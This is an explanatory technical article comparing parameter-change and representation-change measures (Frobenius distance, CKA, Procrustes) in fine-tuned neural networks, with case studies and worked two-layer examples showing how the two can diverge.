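# Why parameter change and representation change in the same neural network layer can disagree, and what that means for fine-tuning analyses

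## What parameter change and representation change measure

Fine-tuning is the further training of a neural network on a new task or dataset. It starts from the parameter values learned in pre-training, an earlier and usually far larger round of training. For example, a language model might be pre-trained on a large part of the public web and then fine-tuned on a few thousand medical questions. The network is called the base model before fine-tuning and the fine-tuned model afterwards.

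Researchers often compare a pre-trained model with its fine-tuned version to find out whether fine-tuning used what pre-training had put there or replaced it. Turkoglu, Marsocci and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reuse or Relearn?* that accuracy on the new task cannot answer this on its own. Researchers therefore also compare the two models layer by layer, looking at either a layer's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, or its activations, which are the numbers the layer produces when both models get the same inputs. Takagi (2022) notes in *On the Effect of Pre-training for Transformer in Different Modality* that changes in weights and activations have no one-to-one correspondence, so either can change in a layer where the other barely does.

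### Layers, weights and activations

A neural network is a chain of functions, its layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers and returns another list, which goes to the next layer. Write $h_{\ell-1}$ for the list that enters layer $\ell$. The layer holds a weight matrix $W_\ell$ with one row for each of its units (also "neurons"). A unit multiplies the incoming numbers by the entries of its row and adds up the products. The total is the unit's summed input, $z$, and a fixed nonlinear function $\varphi$ then turns it into the unit's output:

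$$z_\ell = W_\ell\, h_{\ell-1}, \qquad h_\ell = \varphi(z_\ell).$$

Most real layers also add a constant, the bias, to each summed input. The simplest widely used nonlinearity is ReLU (rectified linear unit), $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The network needs a nonlinearity because a stack of purely linear layers is equivalent to a single matrix multiplication.

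Many deep networks also have residual connections. Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, are among them. With a residual connection, the layer's result does not replace its input; the network adds the two together:

$$r_\ell = r_{\ell-1} + f_\ell(r_{\ell-1}).$$

Here $f_\ell$ stands for everything the layer computes, and the running sum $r$ is the residual stream. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) measures how much a layer matters by deleting its contribution from the sum, running the later layers as usual, and recording how much their activations change.

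### Which numbers count as the layer's output

"The layer's output" can therefore mean at least three things: the summed input $z_\ell$ before the nonlinearity, the result $h_\ell$ after it, or the residual stream $r_\ell$ after the layer has added its part. A claim that a layer's output stayed the same can be true of one and false of another. Suppose fine-tuning moves a ReLU unit's summed input from −1 to −5. The unit's entry in $z_\ell$ changes, but its entry in $h_\ell$ stays at zero because ReLU maps all negative inputs to zero.

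The residual stream raises a different problem, because a recording taken after layer 20 includes everything the first 19 layers added. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) found that the stream's vectors at adjacent layers are relatively similar, and more so in larger models. If a layer's contribution is small compared with the sum, that contribution could change a good deal and still leave the stream after the layer looking much the same.

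A transformer offers even more options. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) records activations at 11 sites within every layer. In Takagi's paper, a block's "output" is the result of the last step of its feed-forward part, before it is added to the residual stream. "Layer" there means an individual module inside a block, and a 12-block model has 108 of them.

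The choice of site affects results even when nothing else varies. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) trained ten transformer encoders that differed only in their random initialization, then measured how often a similarity score matched each sublayer of one network to its counterpart in another. Linear CKA, a score defined below, matched sublayers correctly 95.6% of the time with activations taken just after the scaling step of layer normalization, but only 73.6% with activations taken after the residual addition.

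### Parameter change

Let $W$ be a layer's weights in the base model and $W'$ the same weights in the fine-tuned model. Three formulas are in common use. The first is the l2 distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between entries:

$$\|W' - W\|_F = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{ij} (W'_{ij} - W_{ij})^2}.$$

The subscript marks the Frobenius norm, which is just the ordinary length of the matrix written out as one long vector. Relative Frobenius distance divides this by the length of the base weights, and cosine similarity compares directions only:

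$$\rho = \frac{\|W' - W\|_F}{\|W\|_F}, \qquad \cos(W, W') = \frac{\sum_{ij} W_{ij} W'_{ij}}{\|W\|_F\, \|W'\|_F}.$$

If a layer has only two weights, (3, 4), and fine-tuning changes them to (3, 5), the l2 distance is 1, the relative distance is 1/5 = 0.2, and the cosine similarity is 29/(5√34) ≈ 0.995. If fine-tuning instead doubled the weights to (6, 8), the relative distance would be 1, but the cosine similarity would be exactly 1, the same as if the weights had not changed.

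The plain l2 distance grows with the number of entries, which complicates comparisons between layers. If every weight moves by the same small amount, a feed-forward matrix in the smallest GPT-2 model (768 by 3,072) scores about 55 times higher than a vector of 768 normalization weights. Dividing by $\|W\|_F$ removes most of this effect. Cosine similarity stays close to 1 even under quite large changes. When $W$ and $W'$ have the same norm, $1 - \cos = \rho^2/2$, so a relative change of 10% still gives a cosine of 0.995. *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025) reports consistently high cosine similarities between base and fine-tuned weights and interprets them as evidence that fine-tuning affected only a small part of the representation space. This evidence is weak because cosine similarity can stay high after quite large weight changes, and whether weights can support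 a claim about representations is a separate question.

Relative distances vary widely. Turkoglu and colleagues report 0.055 for the attention layers of Aurora, a weather model, after fine-tuning at its pre-training resolution, and 0.218 after fine-tuning for a finer grid. The feed-forward layers of CROMA, a satellite-image model, reached 1.445 on a crop-classification task, which means the change in the weights was larger in norm than the original weights. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) applies the same formula to a model of orbital motion and finds values below 0.02 in the early blocks and above 0.10 in the deep ones. It treats the increase as support for the view that fine-tuning overwrote the model's physics. Inferring lost knowledge from a weight distance is common, but the formula alone does not justify it.

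A layer's measured weight change also depends on which weights go into the sum. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) defines it over the layer's four attention matrices and leaves out the feed-forward matrices. The paper's activation measures reflect both parts, so they cover more of the layer than its weight measure does.

### Representation change

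Activations depend on the input, so we run both models on the same $n$ probe inputs and record the chosen layer's activations. We stack these in a matrix $H$ for the base model and $H'$ for the fine-tuned model, with one row per probe input and one column per unit. $H$ is the layer's representation of the probe inputs in the base model.

The most direct comparison is the cosine similarity between each input's activation vectors in the two models, averaged over inputs. Zhao and colleagues report this, along with the distance between the two models' average activation vectors. Comparing coordinates directly is reasonable for fine-tuning because unit 7 of the fine-tuned model started out as unit 7 of the base model. It would make no sense for two networks trained from separate random initializations, and the most popular scores for comparing representations were developed for that harder problem.

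Linear CKA (centered kernel alignment), which Kornblith and colleagues proposed for comparing networks, begins by subtracting each column's mean, so that every unit averages zero over the probe inputs. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(H, H') = \frac{\|H'^{\top} H\|_F^2}{\|H^{\top} H\|_F\; \|H'^{\top} H'\|_F}.$$

Linear CKA is the cosine similarity between two tables, one for each model. Each table contains the dot products between the layer's activation vectors for every pair of probe inputs, so it shows which inputs the layer represents similarly. CKA runs from 0 to 1, and 1 − CKA serves as a measure of representation change.

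Procrustes distance looks for the rotation (or reflection) $Q$ that brings one set of activations as close as possible to the other, and reports the distance that remains. In the form that Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2025), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, give in their survey, it is

$$d(H, H') = \min_{Q^{\top}Q = I} \|HQ - H'\|_F = \sqrt{\|H\|_F^2 + \|H'\|_F^2 - 2\,\|H^{\top} H'\|_*}\,.$$

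The last term is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. It appears because rotating $H$ doesn't change its Frobenius norm, so when the square is expanded, only the cross term depends on $Q$, and its maximum is the sum of the singular values of $H^{\top}H'$. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026) uses a normalized version, which centers both matrices and divides each by its Frobenius norm before computing the distance. The result lies between 0 and √2.

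Suppose a single unit has activations 1, 2, 3 on three probe inputs in the base model and 1, 2, 6 in the fine-tuned model. The plain Procrustes distance is 3, the difference between the activations on the last input. Centering gives −1, 0, 1 and −2, −1, 3. Linear CKA, which for one unit equals the squared correlation, is then 5²/(2 · 14) ≈ 0.89. The normalized Procrustes distance is about 0.33.

*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) describes a CKA of 1 as meaning that fine-tuning left the representation unchanged. Strictly, it means unchanged up to rotation, overall scale and a constant shift. Linear CKA and Procrustes distance are different measures, but across Billa's 190 runs under standard training, they always agreed on whether change grew or shrank toward the output.

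### Only one of the two needs data

Computing parameter change requires only the two models' weights. Measuring representation change also requires a set of probe inputs, and the result depends on which inputs are chosen. For example, if two models produced identical activations on every English sentence but different ones on French sentences, a probe set of English text would give a representation change of zero.

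Researchers choose probe inputs in different ways. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) computes CKA separately for sequences from a full artificial grammar and for sequences from one of its parts. Billa uses a fixed set of 290 probe inputs and, as a check, repeats the analysis with random Wikipedia sentences. The ranking stays the same, which gives more confidence in the ranking than in the individual values. Zhao and colleagues draw probe inputs from several benchmarks, including school mathematics and encyclopedia text.

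A transformer produces a separate activation vector for every token (a word or piece of a word), so researchers must also choose how to get one row per input. Billa averages over tokens. Takagi, whose models predict actions in simulated robot tasks, keeps only the vectors from the last time step, for 100 samples. Averaging can hide a change that affects a few tokens strongly, and keeping one position leaves changes at the others unmeasured.

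### What the whole network computes

Fine-tuning also changes the network's final output $F(x)$, which is what the last layer returns on input $x$, for instance a probability for each possible next token. The change in $F$ is a third quantity, separate from the change in any one layer's weights or activations.

Klabunde and colleagues note that if two models' outputs differ, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole difference, but that models with similar outputs may have quite dissimilar representations. The amount of weight change also does not determine the amount of change in $F$. *Not How Many, But Which* (2026) compared the 25 tokens that language models ranked highest before and after fine-tuning on mathematics problems. Training a random subset of the weights hardly changed these lists, while training a carefully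 selected subset did change them, although the weights moved about as far in both cases.

Whether a change in output is visible also depends on how finely the output is measured. In *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026), three of the four models refused harmful requests about 2–3% of the time throughout fine-tuning, but the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a distance between probability distributions, showed that their next-token probabilities were shifting. Any such test covers only the inputs tested. Two networks compute the same function only if $F$ agrees on every possible input, and showing this requires an argument from the weights.

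### A two-layer network to compute by hand

A very small network is enough to tell these quantities apart. It has two inputs, two layers of two ReLU units each, no biases and no residual connections:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_2 h_1), \quad W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

These weights serve as the base model, and $h_2$ is the network's final output, $F(x)$. The probe inputs are (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0).

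Take $x$ = (2, 0). $W_1$ is the identity matrix, so the summed inputs of layer 1 are again (2, 0), and ReLU leaves them alone: $h_1$ = (2, 0). In layer 2 the first unit computes 1·2 + 0·0 = 2 and the second computes −1·2 + 0·0 = −2. ReLU keeps the 2 and turns the −2 into 0, so $h_2$ = (2, 0). The other two inputs go the same way:

| Probe input $x$ | $h_1$ | Summed input of layer 2, $W_2 h_1$ | $h_2$ |
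|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |
| (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, −2) | (2, 0) |
| (3, 0) | (3, 0) | (3, −3) | (3, 0) |

The second unit of layer 2 outputs zero on every input, including the three probe inputs, because $h_1$ is the output of a ReLU, so −1 times its first entry is never positive. The whole network therefore computes $F(x) = (\max(0, x_1),\, 0)$, where $x_1$ is the first entry of $x$. The second entry of $x$, which is zero in all the probe inputs, has no effect on the output.

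Both weight matrices have Frobenius norm √2, so changing a single weight by 1 is a relative parameter change of 1/√2, about 0.71. For the representation measures, the rows of $H$ at layer 2 are (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0), and centering them gives (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 0).

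## Fine-tuned models in which the two measures disagree

### A language model fine-tuned for robot control

In 2022 Takagi applied both measures to the same fine-tuned models and got opposite results. The task was offline reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to control a system from recordings of past behavior, without trial and error. The recordings covered three simulated robots (Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2D), with a million time steps for each, and came from controllers whose training had been stopped early. The model predicts the next action from the last 20 steps. Its input for each step is the robot's state, the action taken, and the total reward still to come in the recording.

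Takagi fine-tuned three transformers for 100,000 steps each. The first, GPT-2, has 12 blocks and was pre-trained on text. The second, iGPT, has the same design but 24 blocks and was pre-trained on images. The third had GPT-2's architecture but random starting weights. Takagi compared each model before and after fine-tuning.

The weights of GPT-2 and iGPT barely changed, with small l2 distances and high cosine similarities. Yet linear CKA was low in almost every layer, so the activations had changed a lot. The random network had larger weight changes and higher CKA, especially in the shallow and middle layers.

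The random network's activations also changed a great deal in most layers, though less than those of the pre-trained models. Only 34 of its 108 layers had a CKA above Takagi's cutoff, and 24 of those were layer normalizations. The paper gives the cutoff as 0.23 in one place and 0.38 in another.

On a scale where 0 is random behavior and 100 is an expert controller, GPT-2 scored 79.5 on Hopper and the random network scored 67.7. iGPT scored below 5 on all three robots. Low CKA with little weight movement appeared both in GPT-2, which learned the task, and in iGPT, which failed, so that combination alone doesn't show that pre-training helped.

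### Takagi's explanation and the new input layers

Takagi's main explanation is that most information in a transformer travels through the residual connections, so a change near the input reaches every later layer, even if those layers keep their old weights. The weight distances fit this explanation, since the shallow layers of the pre-trained models changed more than the rest.

Billa's fine-tuning runs show the same effect more clearly. In one set, Billa froze the bottom half of each network's layers, so the parameter change in those layers was exactly zero, but their activations still changed. In CodeGen-350M, a model of program code, the Procrustes distance was about 0.14 at all three measured depths inside the frozen half, compared with 0.16 to 0.17 when those layers could train. The only weights below the frozen layers are the embeddings, which turn tokens into vectors, so the change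 must have started there.

In an appendix, Takagi suggests three reasons why weights might instead change without much effect on activations: some ReLU units stay at zero, different weights can compute the same function, and CKA ignores some differences between activations. The first does not apply directly to these models, because GPT-2 uses GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU that gives small nonzero outputs for most negative inputs. The third might help explain the random network's higher scores, but not the low scores of GPT-2 and iGPT, because ignoring differences can only make activations look more similar than they are.

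The inputs deserve more consideration than Takagi gives them. GPT-2 was trained on text tokens and could not process a robot's state, so Takagi's models have new embedding layers for the state, the action, the remaining reward and the time step, followed by a new normalization layer. These layers start untrained, and every activation in the network depends on them. Takagi compares weights only in the transformer blocks, so the new layers could have changed a lot, and altered all later activations, without adding to the measured parameter change.

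All three models had new input layers, so these layers alone cannot explain why the random network kept a higher CKA, but they do affect how to interpret GPT-2's low CKA. The "before" activations are GPT-2's responses to robot states passed through an untrained embedding, which are inputs of a kind absent from its pre-training. Comparing activations on text would better test whether the language representations survived.

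The CKA profile looks quite different when a language model is fine-tuned on text. Zhao and colleagues compared OLMo2-32B with its fine-tuned version and found that CKA stayed above 0.98 up to about layer 56, then fell to roughly 0.94 at the final layer. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* also reports the largest CKA changes in the later layers of four models. Low CKA from the first layers onward therefore looks more like a result of Takagi's setting than a general feature of fine-tuning.

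### Why the weights moved so little, and what a single block carried

Takagi's analysis of the gradients suggests that the weights changed little because training was difficult, rather than because the pre-trained weights already suited the task. After the first pass through the data, gradients from different samples conflicted more in GPT-2 and iGPT than in the random network, and such conflict makes training harder.

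iGPT had a further problem. Two sets of normalization parameters in its first block dominated the gradient. Training used gradient clipping, which shrinks the whole gradient whenever its length passes a limit, so the oversized entries dragged all the others down with them. When Takagi removed the clipping for a 10-epoch run, iGPT predicted actions much better, although its scores on the task hardly improved. A small parameter change can thus be a sign of obstructed training.

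Takagi also tested whether the barely changed blocks held anything useful. Each test replaced one of the random network's 12 blocks with the corresponding GPT-2 block and fine-tuned the result with access to only the current time step. Under that restriction, the full GPT-2 scored 83.7 on Hopper and the fully random network scored −0.2. Every single-block replacement except block 1, the second from the input, learned faster than the random network.

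The effect was clearest on Hopper. It was weaker on the other two robots, where the fully random network could also learn without context with at least one of the two random seeds. The experiment, which doesn't rely on CKA or weight distance, shows that something in a single pre-trained block can speed up learning. Takagi's conclusions about reuse may not follow from this result.

The study is a convincing example that the two measures can diverge, but it is small and gives little evidence of how often they do. Takagi names the single random seed and the few datasets as limitations, although the appendix repeats much of the analysis with a second seed. The CKA scores are based on only 100 samples.

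### Channels with changed weights and channels with changed activations

A comparison of whole layers could miss agreement at a finer scale, because the few units whose weights changed most might also be the ones whose activations changed most. Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this channel by channel in *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization*. A channel is a single number in a module's output, and for most modules it corresponds to one row of a weight matrix.

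Their main comparison is between Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general assistant, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which is specialized in mathematics. The two were developed separately from the same pre-trained model, so the weight differences between them combine the effects of two courses of training.

Jin and colleagues ran both models on the same texts, 1,500 for each combination of language and subject, and averaged each channel's absolute activation difference over the answer tokens. They also measured the l2 distance between the two models' weights for each channel. They then ranked the channels by each measure, took the top 1% from each ranking, 17,505 in all, and counted how many appeared in both.

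Two unrelated rankings would share 1% of their top channels. The actual overlap was 4.66% for English mathematics, 5.35% for English science, 5.62% for Arabic mathematics and 3.83% for Arabic science. So a channel with a very large weight difference was several times more likely than average to show a very large activation difference, but about 95% of each top group was missing from the other.

Those four figures come from the low end of the paper's results. For the same pair of models, the appendix covers 11 languages, and the overlap runs from 2.7% for Chinese mathematics to 21.7% for Hungarian mathematics. It also includes true comparisons of a base model with fine-tuned versions, all built on LLaMA-2-13B:

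| Fine-tuned version of LLaMA-2-13B | Overlap on English mathematics, science and code |
|---|---|
| WizardMath | 9.2–9.6% |
| Tulu-2-DPO | 18.8–19.9% |
| WizardLM | 30.0–36.2% |

The two measures still usually disagree in all of these cases, but the size of the disagreement depends heavily on the training recipe. The 4–6% range comes from two sibling models on four selected tasks, so it can't be taken as typical of fine-tuning.

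Scale may also explain part of the mismatch. Jin and colleagues rank absolute differences, so a channel whose activations are normally in the hundreds can enter the top 1% after a small relative change. In the Qwen pairs, typical differences were around 1 and the largest reached about 1,000. Dividing each difference by the channel's usual activation size could change the ranking, and possibly the overlap.

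### What the activation-selected parameters recovered

Jin and colleagues then tested whether the channels selected by activation affected what the model can do. The mathematics model had become worse at science. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it averaged 12.3% across nine languages, while the general model averaged 25.5%. They selected the top 1% of channels for science in each language and moved their weights 40% of the way toward the general model's values, which changed 4.73% of the parameters.

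Science accuracy rose to 16.0%, closing about 28% of the gap, while accuracy on English and Chinese mathematics fell from 88.2% to 87.4%. With a wider selection (11.35% of the parameters) and a short round of further training, science accuracy reached 19.2%, compared with 16.7% for the same training without any transfer.

The closest alternative that selects by weight change is TIES, a merging method that keeps only the largest weight differences. It reached 13.0% before further training. The comparison is loose because TIES selects individual weights while Jin and colleagues select whole channels, but it suggests that activations are a better guide than weight change to which weights matter for science.

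The transfer may have restored the model's tendency to answer in the expected form more than any knowledge of science. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%, and the general model averages 25.5%. A model that scores 12.3% is doing worse than chance, usually because it often fails to give a usable answer.

The advantage also shrank in the LLaMA-2 family. When Jin and colleagues merged three specialized models into one, they chose a setting that selected 90% of the channels for each ability, and the merged model averaged 41.8%. Adding up the models' weight differences gave 41.6%.

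### Giving every layer the same relative movement

The studies above compare weight and activation changes after training, whereas Billa intervened on the weight movement. The full study has 240 fine-tuning runs on 15 models with 125 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each run, Billa measured the Procrustes distance at seven depths and fitted a straight line to distance against depth. A positive slope means that representation change grows toward the output. Under standard training, the slope was positive in 189 of 190 runs.

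An obvious suspicion is that later layers change more because they sit closer to the training loss and receive larger updates. Billa's "equal-step" control removes that difference. After each step of the optimizer, it rescales every layer's update $\Delta W_\ell$ to the same fraction of the layer's weight norm:

$$W_\ell \leftarrow W_\ell + \tau\, \frac{\|W_\ell\|_F}{\|\Delta W_\ell\|_F}\, \Delta W_\ell, \qquad \tau = 0.001.$$

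Suppose two layers both have weights with norm 50, and the optimizer moves one by 0.01 and the other by 0.2. The control rescales both steps to length 0.05 without changing their directions. If larger updates fully explained the slope, it should disappear under this control.

Billa applied the control to five transformers of two designs. In a sequential block, the feed-forward part works on what the attention part has just produced. In a parallel block, both parts read the same input and the network adds their outputs. Each model trained on four objectives. Two involve predicting missing or upcoming words. The other two, SimCSE and Barlow Twins, train the model to give matching vectors to two versions of the same sentence, and Billa calls them contrastive. Each cell shows the slope under standard training, then under equal steps:

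| Model | Block type | Language modeling | Span prediction | SimCSE | Barlow Twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | sequential | 0.265 → 0.238 | 0.234 → 0.239 | 0.546 → 0.668 | 0.639 → 0.666 |
| OPT-125m | sequential | 0.208 → 0.296 | 0.187 → 0.385 | 0.332 → −0.233 | 0.304 → 0.348 |
| GPT-2 medium | sequential | 0.513 → 0.605 | 0.438 → 0.595 | 0.849 → −0.006 | 0.648 → 0.384 |
| Pythia-160m | parallel | 0.131 → −0.000 | 0.179 → 0.018 | 0.418 → −0.106 | 0.283 → −0.236 |
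| CodeGen-350M | parallel | 0.272 → 0.160 | 0.314 → 0.162 | 0.397 → −0.146 | 0.278 → −0.159 |

Billa counts 10 of 12 sequential cases and 2 of 8 parallel ones in which the slope stayed positive. Pythia's slope of 0.018 counts as a collapse in this tally but as a survival in another that groups the results by objective. A count of 3 of 8 parallel cases would therefore be as defensible.

The difference between sequential and parallel designs did not persist in larger models. On language modeling, the equal-step slope was 0.099 for OPT-1.3B, which is sequential, and 0.265 for Pythia-1.4B, which is parallel. Pythia's slope had been zero at 160 million parameters. Billa therefore treats the architectural difference as a description of small models.

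### What the control says about cause

Where the slope remains, larger steps in the later layers cannot be its only cause. This result is solid for ten of the twelve sequential cases. The later layers did not necessarily contribute more to the representation change, because their activations also include change inherited from earlier layers. Equal steps in every layer could produce a rising profile through accumulation alone.

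The collapses are harder to interpret. Under standard training, contrastive objectives send almost no gradient to the shallow layers of these causal models. The control still forces those layers to take full-sized steps, which Billa suggests are mostly noise. In OPT-125m trained with SimCSE, the Procrustes distance at the shallowest depth rose from 0.009 under standard training to 1.19 under equal steps, out of a maximum of 1.41. The slope turned negative because the control disrupted layers that standard training had barely changed. This shows that weight movement can drive representation change, but it is weak evidence about what produced the original slope.

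A slope near zero can also occur when the change varies widely with depth. For Pythia-160m on language modeling, the equal-step distance was 0.37 near the input, 0.96 at 40% depth and 0.48 at the output, and a straight line fitted to this rise and fall is flat. Under standard training none of the seven values exceeded 0.28, so the control also greatly increased the total change, even though Billa chose $\tau$ to keep it comparable.

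Finally, the control fixes the length of each step but not the total parameter change, so two layers under the control can still end up with very different totals. Billa gives a budget of 15,625 steps for the small-model runs. If each step had length 0.001 and an unrelated random direction, the steps would add up to a relative distance of about 0.125, because the total grows with the square root of the number of steps. If all the steps pointed in the same direction, the distance would be more than a hundred times larger.

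### Other comparisons from 2026

*Memorize Theorems, Not Instances* (2026) has perhaps the sharpest contrast, because it compares two fine-tuned versions of the same base model on the same prompts. One version came from ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and the other is called T-All. T-All's weights moved further, by 0.602% of their original norm compared with 0.506% for ordinary fine-tuning, but its activations moved much less, by an average of 27.8% compared with 87.1%. Both differences held in all 28 blocks.

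The version whose weights moved about a fifth further had about a third as much activation drift. The drift measure compares activation vectors point by point, so it also counts rotations that CKA would ignore, and some of the 87.1% could be rotation. Ranking these two models by parameter change would still give the wrong order for how much their activations moved.

*Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* compares the two measures layer by layer in six sets of models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. It measures representation change indirectly. The researchers computed CKA between all pairs of recording sites within a model and reduced the results to a single coordinate per site. A layer's displacement is the shift in its average coordinate after training, so it reflects how the layer's relation to the other layers changed. Across twelve comparisons, the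 median rank correlation between displacement and relative weight change was −0.014. In the typical comparison, therefore, a layer's relative weight change did not help predict its displacement, although the two may have been correlated in some individual models.

The same researchers copied spans of layers from reasoning-trained models into instruction-tuned siblings. In all 18 combinations of model and mathematics test, spans chosen by displacement gave higher average accuracy than equally wide spans chosen where the weights changed most. They also beat spans chosen by a different CKA-based profile, so the result favors displacement specifically, not representation measures in general.

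The two kinds of measure sometimes agree. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) presents a method that limits how far training can rotate the dominant output directions of each weight matrix. In three models, this kept the average activations closer to the base model's than ordinary fine-tuning and two other methods did. The weight measure here is the angle through which those directions turn, not the distance the weights move.

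## Change a layer makes itself and change it inherits from earlier layers

A layer's activations depend on its weights and its input. Fine-tuning can change both, but parameter change measures only the change in the weights. A layer can therefore keep its weights and still produce new activations, because changes in earlier layers alter its input. A few lines of algebra can separate the two effects, though less cleanly than this description suggests.

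### The identity for a linear layer

Take a layer that only multiplies its input by a weight matrix, $z = Wh$. Fine-tuning turns the weights into $W + \Delta W$, and changes in earlier layers turn the input into $h + \Delta h$. Multiplying out $(W + \Delta W)(h + \Delta h)$ and subtracting the old output $Wh$ leaves

$$\Delta z = \underbrace{\Delta W\, h}_{\text{own change}} + \underbrace{W \Delta h}_{\text{inherited change}} + \underbrace{\Delta W\, \Delta h}_{\text{interaction}}.$$

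*A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (Yang, Simon and Bernstein, 2023) uses this identity to study how activations change in a single training step. The identity also holds across all of fine-tuning because it doesn't require the changes to be small.

A layer's own change is how its output would change if only its weights changed, and its inherited change is how its output would change if only its input changed. The interaction is the change in the weights applied to the change in the input, so it is zero if either stayed the same.

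Suppose the layer has one weight, which goes from 2 to 3, while its input goes from 3 to 5. The output rises from 6 to 15. Of that increase of 9, 3 comes from the layer's own change (1·3), 4 from the inherited change (2·2) and 2 from the interaction between them (1·2).

The terms can also cancel. If the input had instead fallen from 3 to 2, the output would still be 6, because an inherited change of −2 and an interaction of −1 would offset the layer's own change of +3. To conclude that a weight update moves the activations, Yang and colleagues have to assume that the terms do not cancel perfectly. *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024) similarly warns that the terms of the same expansion may reinforce or offset one another.

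If nothing in particular aligns the two changes, the size of the interaction relative to the own change is roughly the size of $\Delta h$ relative to $h$, and its size relative to the inherited change is roughly the size of $\Delta W$ relative to $W$. If the weights moved by 2% and the input by 50%, the inherited change would be around 25 times the own change, and the interaction about half the own change. This is only a rule of thumb, because training tends to align weight updates with the inputs, but it suggests that small weight changes alongside large activation changes are fairly ordinary for a deep layer.

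### Nonlinear layers and the order of substitution

Real layers are not linear, so the product no longer splits into neat terms. Write $f$ for everything the layer computes with its base weights and $f'$ for what it computes with its fine-tuned weights, and let $h$ and $h'$ be its inputs in the two models. The total change $f'(h') - f(h)$ can be reached in two steps, by replacing either the weights or the input first:

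$$\begin{aligned}
\text{weights first:}\quad & [f'(h) - f(h)] + [f'(h') - f'(h)] \\
\text{input first:}\quad & [f(h') - f(h)] + [f'(h') - f(h')]
\end{aligned}$$

Both lines are exact, and each has one bracket for the weights and one for the input. The brackets generally have different values in the two lines. In the one-weight example, replacing the weight first gives an own change of 3 and an inherited change of 6. Replacing the input first gives an inherited change of 4 and an own change of 5. The discrepancy is the interaction of 2, which goes to whichever replacement comes second. For any layer it equals

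$$I = f'(h') - f'(h) - f(h') + f(h).$$

So a statement such as "60% of this layer's change is inherited" has no definite meaning until someone specifies whether the weights or the input changes first. Averaging the two orders would give each side half the interaction, which is a reasonable convention but not the one true split. An analysis can avoid the choice by separately reporting the layer's own change at the old input, the inherited change through the old weights, and the interaction.

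Published methods use both orders. *FeatCal* (2026), which compares a merged model with the specialized models it combines, replaces the weights first. It measures a layer's "local mismatch" at the specialized model's input, then passes the drift from earlier layers through the merged weights. A method by Nuti and colleagues, explained below, measures a layer's own change at the fine-tuned input, which amounts to replacing the input first.

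Medical statisticians have the same problem when a treatment works partly through an intermediate variable. Here the treatment is fine-tuning and the intermediate variable is the layer's input. Fine-tuning affects the layer's output directly through the layer's new weights and indirectly through its new input. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* distinguishes "pure" from "total" direct effects by whether the intermediate variable is held at its untreated or its treated value. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* defines a mediated interaction whose formula has the same four terms as $I$.

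When both changes are small, the interaction is much smaller and the order hardly matters. Adila, Cooper and colleagues work out this case in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) for the gated feed-forward block of many current language models, $f(h) = W_d\,(\varphi(W_g h) \odot W_u h)$, where $\odot$ multiplies vectors entry by entry. To first order, a changed input enters through $W_g \Delta h$ and $W_u \Delta h$. Changed weights enter at the same places, through $\Delta W_g\, h$ and $\Delta W_u\, h$, and add one more term, $\Delta W_d\, m$, where $m$ is the vector that $W_d$ multiplies. On a given example, a shift in the block's input can therefore look just like a change in $W_g$ or $W_u$, and you couldn't tell from the block's output alone which had happened.

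### Two changes that have no effect alone

The two-layer network introduced earlier is the most extreme example of the problem. In the base model, $W_1$ is the identity matrix and $W_2$ has the rows (1, 0) and (−1, 0). On the probe input $x$ = (2, 0), both $h_1$ and $h_2$ are (2, 0).

Suppose only the first row of $W_2$ changes, from (1, 0) to (1, 5). The first unit of layer 2 still outputs 2 (now 1·2 + 5·0), because the new weight of 5 multiplies an entry that is zero on every probe input. The layer's weights have changed by 5/√2 ≈ 3.5 times their base norm, but $h_2$ is the same.

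If we restore $W_2$ and change only the second row of $W_1$, from (0, 1) to (1, 1), the second unit of layer 1 computes 1·2 + 1·0 = 2, so $h_1$ becomes (2, 2). But the base $W_2$ multiplies the second entry of $h_1$ by zero, so $h_2$ is again (2, 0).

With both changes in place, the first unit of layer 2 computes 1·2 + 5·2 = 12.

| $h_2$ for $x$ = (2, 0) | Base $W_2$ | First row of $W_2$ is (1, 5) |
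|---|---|---|
| Base $W_1$ | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Second row of $W_1$ is (1, 1) | (2, 0) | (12, 0) |

The other probe inputs behave the same way, so the first unit's outputs go from 1, 2, 3 to 6, 12, 18. In the linear identity, $\Delta W_2\, h_1$ and $W_2\, \Delta h_1$ are both zero, so all of the sixfold increase comes from the interaction term $\Delta W_2\, \Delta h_1$. The entire change counts as inherited if we replace layer 2's weights before its input, and as layer 2's own if we replace the input first.

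*Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* gives a similar medical example from Pearl and Mackenzie. A drug activates certain proteins and works with them to fight a disease. Neither works alone, so the drug's direct and indirect effects are both zero even though the patient recovers.

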